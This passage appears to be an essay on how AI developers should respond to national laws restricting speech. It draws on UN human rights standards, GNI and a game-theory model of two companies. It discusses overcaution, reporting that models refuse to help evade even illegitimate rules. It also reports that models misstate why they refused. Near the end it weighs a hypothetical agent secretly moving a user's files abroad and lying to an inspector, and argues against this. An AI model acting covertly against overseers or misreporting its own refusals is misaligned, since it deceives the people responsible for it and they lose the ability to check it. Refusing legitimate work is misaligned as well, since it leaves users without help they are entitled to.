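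| Necessary and proportionate | Disputed | Not met for ordinary criticism |

The ban on criticizing the ruler is the easier case. In the Committee's view, heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, and an insult to a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty. A law against knowingly false accusations of murder could still pass the test if it protected presidents and ordinary citizens equally. The Committee also rejects blasphemy laws unless they target incitement to hatred. A developer applying the test to Turkey's July order would therefore have to read the posts one by one. The September order is harder to defend, because the Committee generally requires restrictions on websites and similar systems to target specific content instead of blocking a whole service.

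The Committee has not settled whether the covenant permits the ban on Holocaust denial. In 1996 it found that France had not violated the covenant by convicting Robert Faurisson for calling the gas chambers a myth, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism and the conviction protected the Jewish community. It relied on the French government's arguments that the conviction was necessary, noting that it had seen nothing to undermine them. It also warned that applying the same statute in other circumstances could violate the covenant. In 2011 the Committee said in General Comment No. 34 that laws penalizing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant, and cited Faurisson's case in a footnote.

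The two positions are compatible if the Committee objects to punishing historical error but accepts punishing denial that stirs up hatred. Article 20 of the covenant even requires states to prohibit advocacy of religious or racial hatred that amounts to incitement. The Committee would probably accept a law limited to such cases, but not a general ban on mistaken views of the past. Many statutes fall between the two, and the Committee left open whether those are acceptable, which a developer's lawyers can't settle.

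France's ban on Holocaust denial would rarely change a model's answers, because Holocaust denial is false and a specification that requires accurate answers already rules out what Grok wrote. A French user who asks about Auschwitz loses nothing under the ban, whereas a law against repeating criticism of the president would deny users true information about their own government. The exceptions would be unusual requests, such as a novelist's request for a monologue by a character who denies the Holocaust.

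The Lantern Party ban fails more clearly than either. The Committee states that governments may never use the permitted purposes to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy. If the party really organized attacks, a ban on helping it recruit could be necessary, but banning descriptions of its program would still go much further than the threat required.

### What companies should do about a bad law

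The three-part test is for assessing a law, but it doesn't cover whether a company should obey a law that fails. Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles comes closer to answering that question. Under it, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights. When the two conflict, they should "seek ways to honour" those rights as far as circumstances allow, and be able to demonstrate their efforts. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a legal compliance issue wherever they operate.

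Principle 23 leaves open whether a company may break the law when it has no other way to respect a right. Under the official commentary on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, as quoted in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. IV Paragraph 38*, companies should honor human rights as fully as they can without violating domestic law. Under that standard, a chatbot could not describe the Lantern Party where the law forbids it. Under Principle 23, the developer could argue that the chatbot should describe the party anyway, though the principle doesn't explicitly permit this.

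The Global Network Initiative (GNI) principles take the same approach as Principle 23. Members should obey the law and respect rights, and where the two conflict, they should avoid or minimize the harm. GNI advises AI companies to challenge, limit or mitigate compliance with demands that fail its criteria of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. GNI doesn't decide whether members should enter or leave a country, and it acknowledges that its principles contain "no easy answers". The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) found companies using methods that included limited compliance, global policies with local exemptions, joint engagement with governments and lawsuits against the conflicting law.

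These standards point to a fairly definite sequence of steps for the ban on describing the Lantern Party. The developer should ask for the demand in writing, read it as narrowly as the wording permits and challenge it if there is an independent court. If it still has to comply, it should restrict the answer only in that country and tell users there. The Oversight Board counts local blocking among the less restrictive ways to comply with such laws, because the content remains available elsewhere. The standards don't settle whether the developer should break the law or leave the country if the government rejects all of this and demands that the model omit the information without telling users.

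### Keeping a minimum that no law can change

A developer that adopts a common minimum with local variation has to decide what the minimum contains, as OpenAI did with its red-line principles. Human rights law offers a starting point. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about human rights, points out that the prohibitions of slavery, torture and arbitrary detention cannot be weighed against other interests. A developer could refuse to help with any of these abuses, regardless of local law.

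One objection is that such a minimum protects too little. Freedom of expression isn't an absolute right, so a list of absolute rights wouldn't protect a description of the Lantern Party. If the developer adds more rights to the list, it is again imposing its own view of which laws are acceptable.

The developer can reply that it doesn't have to invent the additions, because the Committee has already identified some restrictions that can never be justified, including punishing a news outlet solely for criticizing the government. A developer could add these to its minimum and cite a public text that governments helped to establish through the covenant. This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the charge of foreign interference, since a state that never ratified the covenant can still object. The longer list would also force the developer out of more countries.

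### Refusing openly but never lying

A developer might instead accept any ban on giving information, as long as its model refuses openly, tells the user why and never states something false. This position depends on a moral difference between withholding information openly and giving a false answer. A user who is told that information was withheld knows to look elsewhere, but a user who gets a false answer has no reason to, and she may act on it or repeat it to other people.

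A series of true sentences can mislead as badly as a lie. Suppose the law lets a chatbot report that prosecutors charged the Lantern Party's leader with fraud but forbids it to report that a court acquitted him. A notice that some legal information is missing would hardly correct the impression that he is guilty. The developer could extend the rule so that the chatbot refuses the whole question when the permitted facts would mislead without the forbidden ones. This would make the chatbot less useful, but would stop a government from making it tell only a misleading part of a story.

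The notice must also be accurate, and GPT-4.1 isn't the only model that explains its refusals unreliably. In the Oversight Board's test, Gemini 3 Pro told a user connecting from Australia that it couldn't generate content that violated Thailand's laws on insulting the king. Some models claimed a general policy against criticizing named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. Software that records which legal rule blocked an answer could produce a more reliable notice than the model can.

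The Oversight Board also wants notices to contain more than OpenAI has promised. It asks companies to name the jurisdiction and the restriction, and to disclose legal requirements, formal government requests and informal pressure. Informal pressure is the most important addition, because if notices covered only legal requirements, governments and developers would both have a reason to arrange restrictions informally, for example through a minister's phone call to the developer's local office.

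### Deferring only to laws made in the right way

A third compromise is to obey restrictive laws when a country makes and applies them fairly. This follows from the argument about self-government, since the reason to respect a parliament's decision is that citizens had a say in it. Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* suggests two signs of fairness: the law clearly defines the prohibited content, and independent courts decide who is responsible for it. A developer could check both without deciding whether it agrees with the law.

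Critics can object that elected majorities also pass laws that violate rights. GNI notes that even advanced democracies do so, and a fair vote doesn't make it acceptable to silence a minority. But an autocracy may have sensible rules against selling fake medicine. A developer that published a ranking of governments would also invite retaliation from those ranked lowest.

These objections are good reasons to treat procedure as a presumption instead of a final answer. The developer could assess each law instead of each government, and require stronger evidence that a law is necessary when citizens had no way to oppose it or challenge it in court. A rule against fake medicine would easily meet this standard in any country. A ban on an opposition party would face strict scrutiny even in a democracy, because it prevents voters from correcting a mistake later.

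People at the company should make these assessments, rather than leaving the model to improvise them during a conversation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models weigh rights differently depending on the language, question format and framing. Two users in one country could then get different answers because one wrote in Arabic and the other in English. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models also refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A published decision for each law would at least be consistent, and outsiders could criticize it.

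The rule against lying is the hardest of the three compromises to give up, because a developer can follow it without judging any government. It works best together with a short list of minimum standards. The presumption based on procedure can then guide the developer in the cases in between, where it has to decide how hard to resist.

### Why two companies may both give in

A developer that wants to resist also has to consider its competitors. In an invented example, Alder and Birch are the only two AI companies serving a country whose users are worth $100 million a year. The government demands that both chatbots leave out the Lantern Party without telling users. Complying would cost each company $30 million a year, counting lost trust in other countries and the value it places on its own principles.

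If both comply, they share the market equally, and each gets 50 − 30 = 20. If only one complies, it gets 100 − 30 = 70, and the government blocks the other. If both refuse, there is an 80% chance that the government backs down because it doesn't want to lose both services, and a 20% chance that it blocks both. Each then expects 0.8 × 50 = 40. The table gives Alder's result first, in millions of dollars a year.

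| | Birch complies | Birch refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder complies | 20, 20 | 70, 0 |
| Alder refuses | 0, 70 | 40, 40 |

Alder does better by complying whatever Birch does. It gets 20 rather than 0 if Birch complies, and 70 rather than 40 if Birch refuses. The same is true of Birch, so both comply and get 20 each, although each could expect 40 if both refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

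A joint commitment would change the result if each company agreed to pay a large enough penalty whenever it complied with such a demand. With a $35 million penalty, a company that complies alone gets 70 − 35 = 35, less than the 40 it would get by refusing. If both comply, each gets 20 − 35 = −15, less than the 0 it would get by refusing. Refusing is then better whatever the other company does, as it is with any penalty above $30 million.

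The companies might also both keep refusing without a penalty if they expect many such demands. Suppose the demand returns every year, and once either company complies, both comply from then on. The first to comply gets 70 for one year and 20 a year afterward, instead of 40 every year. If each company values next year's money at a fraction d of this year's, refusing is worthwhile when 40 ≥ 70(1 − d) + 20d, so d must be at least 0.6. Most companies value next year's revenue at well over 60% of this year's. But the threat that the other company will also comply works only if each can see what the other does, and silent omission is hard to detect. A promise to publish government demands, or to let auditors check compliance, may therefore matter more than a promise to refuse.

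The example depends heavily on the 80% chance that the government backs down. Both companies prefer joint refusal only if 50 times that chance is more than 20, so the chance has to be above 40%. In a country with strong local chatbots, it could be close to zero. China had Baidu when Google stopped censoring its search results, and the government didn't change its rules. If both companies refused there, both would have to leave, and a joint commitment would only ensure that neither profited from the other's departure. A third company that hadn't signed could take the whole market.

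GNI is the closest existing commitment, but it is much weaker than the one in the example. Its members, which include Google, Microsoft and Facebook, accept independent assessments of how they handle government demands, but the individual assessments are confidential and members don't promise to refuse anything in particular. They also agree to work together on policy, which could lead to a limited version of the pact. If every developer promised only to show an omission notice, a government that objected would have to block all of them over a sentence that reveals none of the banned content. Such a promise might also be safer under competition law than an agreement between rivals to boycott a country.

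### When an agent would have to act

So far, disobeying has mostly meant giving an answer that a law forbids. An AI agent can break the law in more ways, because it can send messages and change or delete files. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes degrees of disobedience by how much autonomy a system has, from refusing an instruction to intervening on its own. It also discusses when agents shouldn't disobey, using the example of HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

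Suppose a woman in the country that bans descriptions of the Lantern Party asks an agent to sort her email, and the messages show that she is the party's treasurer. The law requires every online service to report party members to the police. The agent could report her. It could finish the task and report nothing, which breaks the law through inaction. It could stop and warn her, which the law may also forbid. Or it could move her files to a foreign server and tell an inspector that they never existed.

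Reporting her is morally much worse than refusing to describe the party, because a user can look elsewhere after a refusal but can't undo a report that puts her in prison. The agent would also be using information she gave it for a different purpose. Under Principle 23, companies should treat contributing to a gross abuse like this as seriously as a legal violation. The danger is real, as shown by the four people convicted after Yahoo disclosed their data. A developer that can't lawfully avoid such reports shouldn't offer the agent in that country.

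This doesn't mean the agent should hide her files. Saying nothing protects her without deceiving anyone. To lie to an inspector, the agent would have to judge that the law is illegitimate, that the inspector is acting under it and that the lie won't make things worse for her. If it is wrong about any of these, it may have obstructed an honest investigation. An agent disposed to lie would also repeat the decision for thousands of users, and its developer might not find out until later, whereas a person who lies to protect a fugitive decides once and can answer for it in court. The proposal for law-following AI would rule out such deception where it is illegal, but if it also required the agent to obey the reporting law, it would give the treasurer little protection.

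A refusal can break the law too, so legality alone doesn't separate withholding from acting. The main difference is therefore how hard a mistake is to reverse, which makes an agent that declines to take part in an unjust law easier to defend than one that works secretly against it.

A rule that agents and their developers must never help the police would also be too broad. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had shared with an undercover officer. The request was narrow, concerned child safety and helped solve the case. The same technique could identify everyone who had asked about the Lantern Party. Whether the developer should cooperate depends on the law behind the request and how many people the request covers, much as with limits on speech.

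The developer can protect users best before any request for their data arrives. According to Abdalla, agents connected to email, workplace chat or a browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords, but a government can get only what the company has collected and kept. If the developer never stored the treasurer's messages, or encrypted them in a way it couldn't read, it can truthfully tell the police it has nothing to give them. This is legal where the law doesn't require companies to keep such data, but deleting the messages after the police have asked for them usually isn't.
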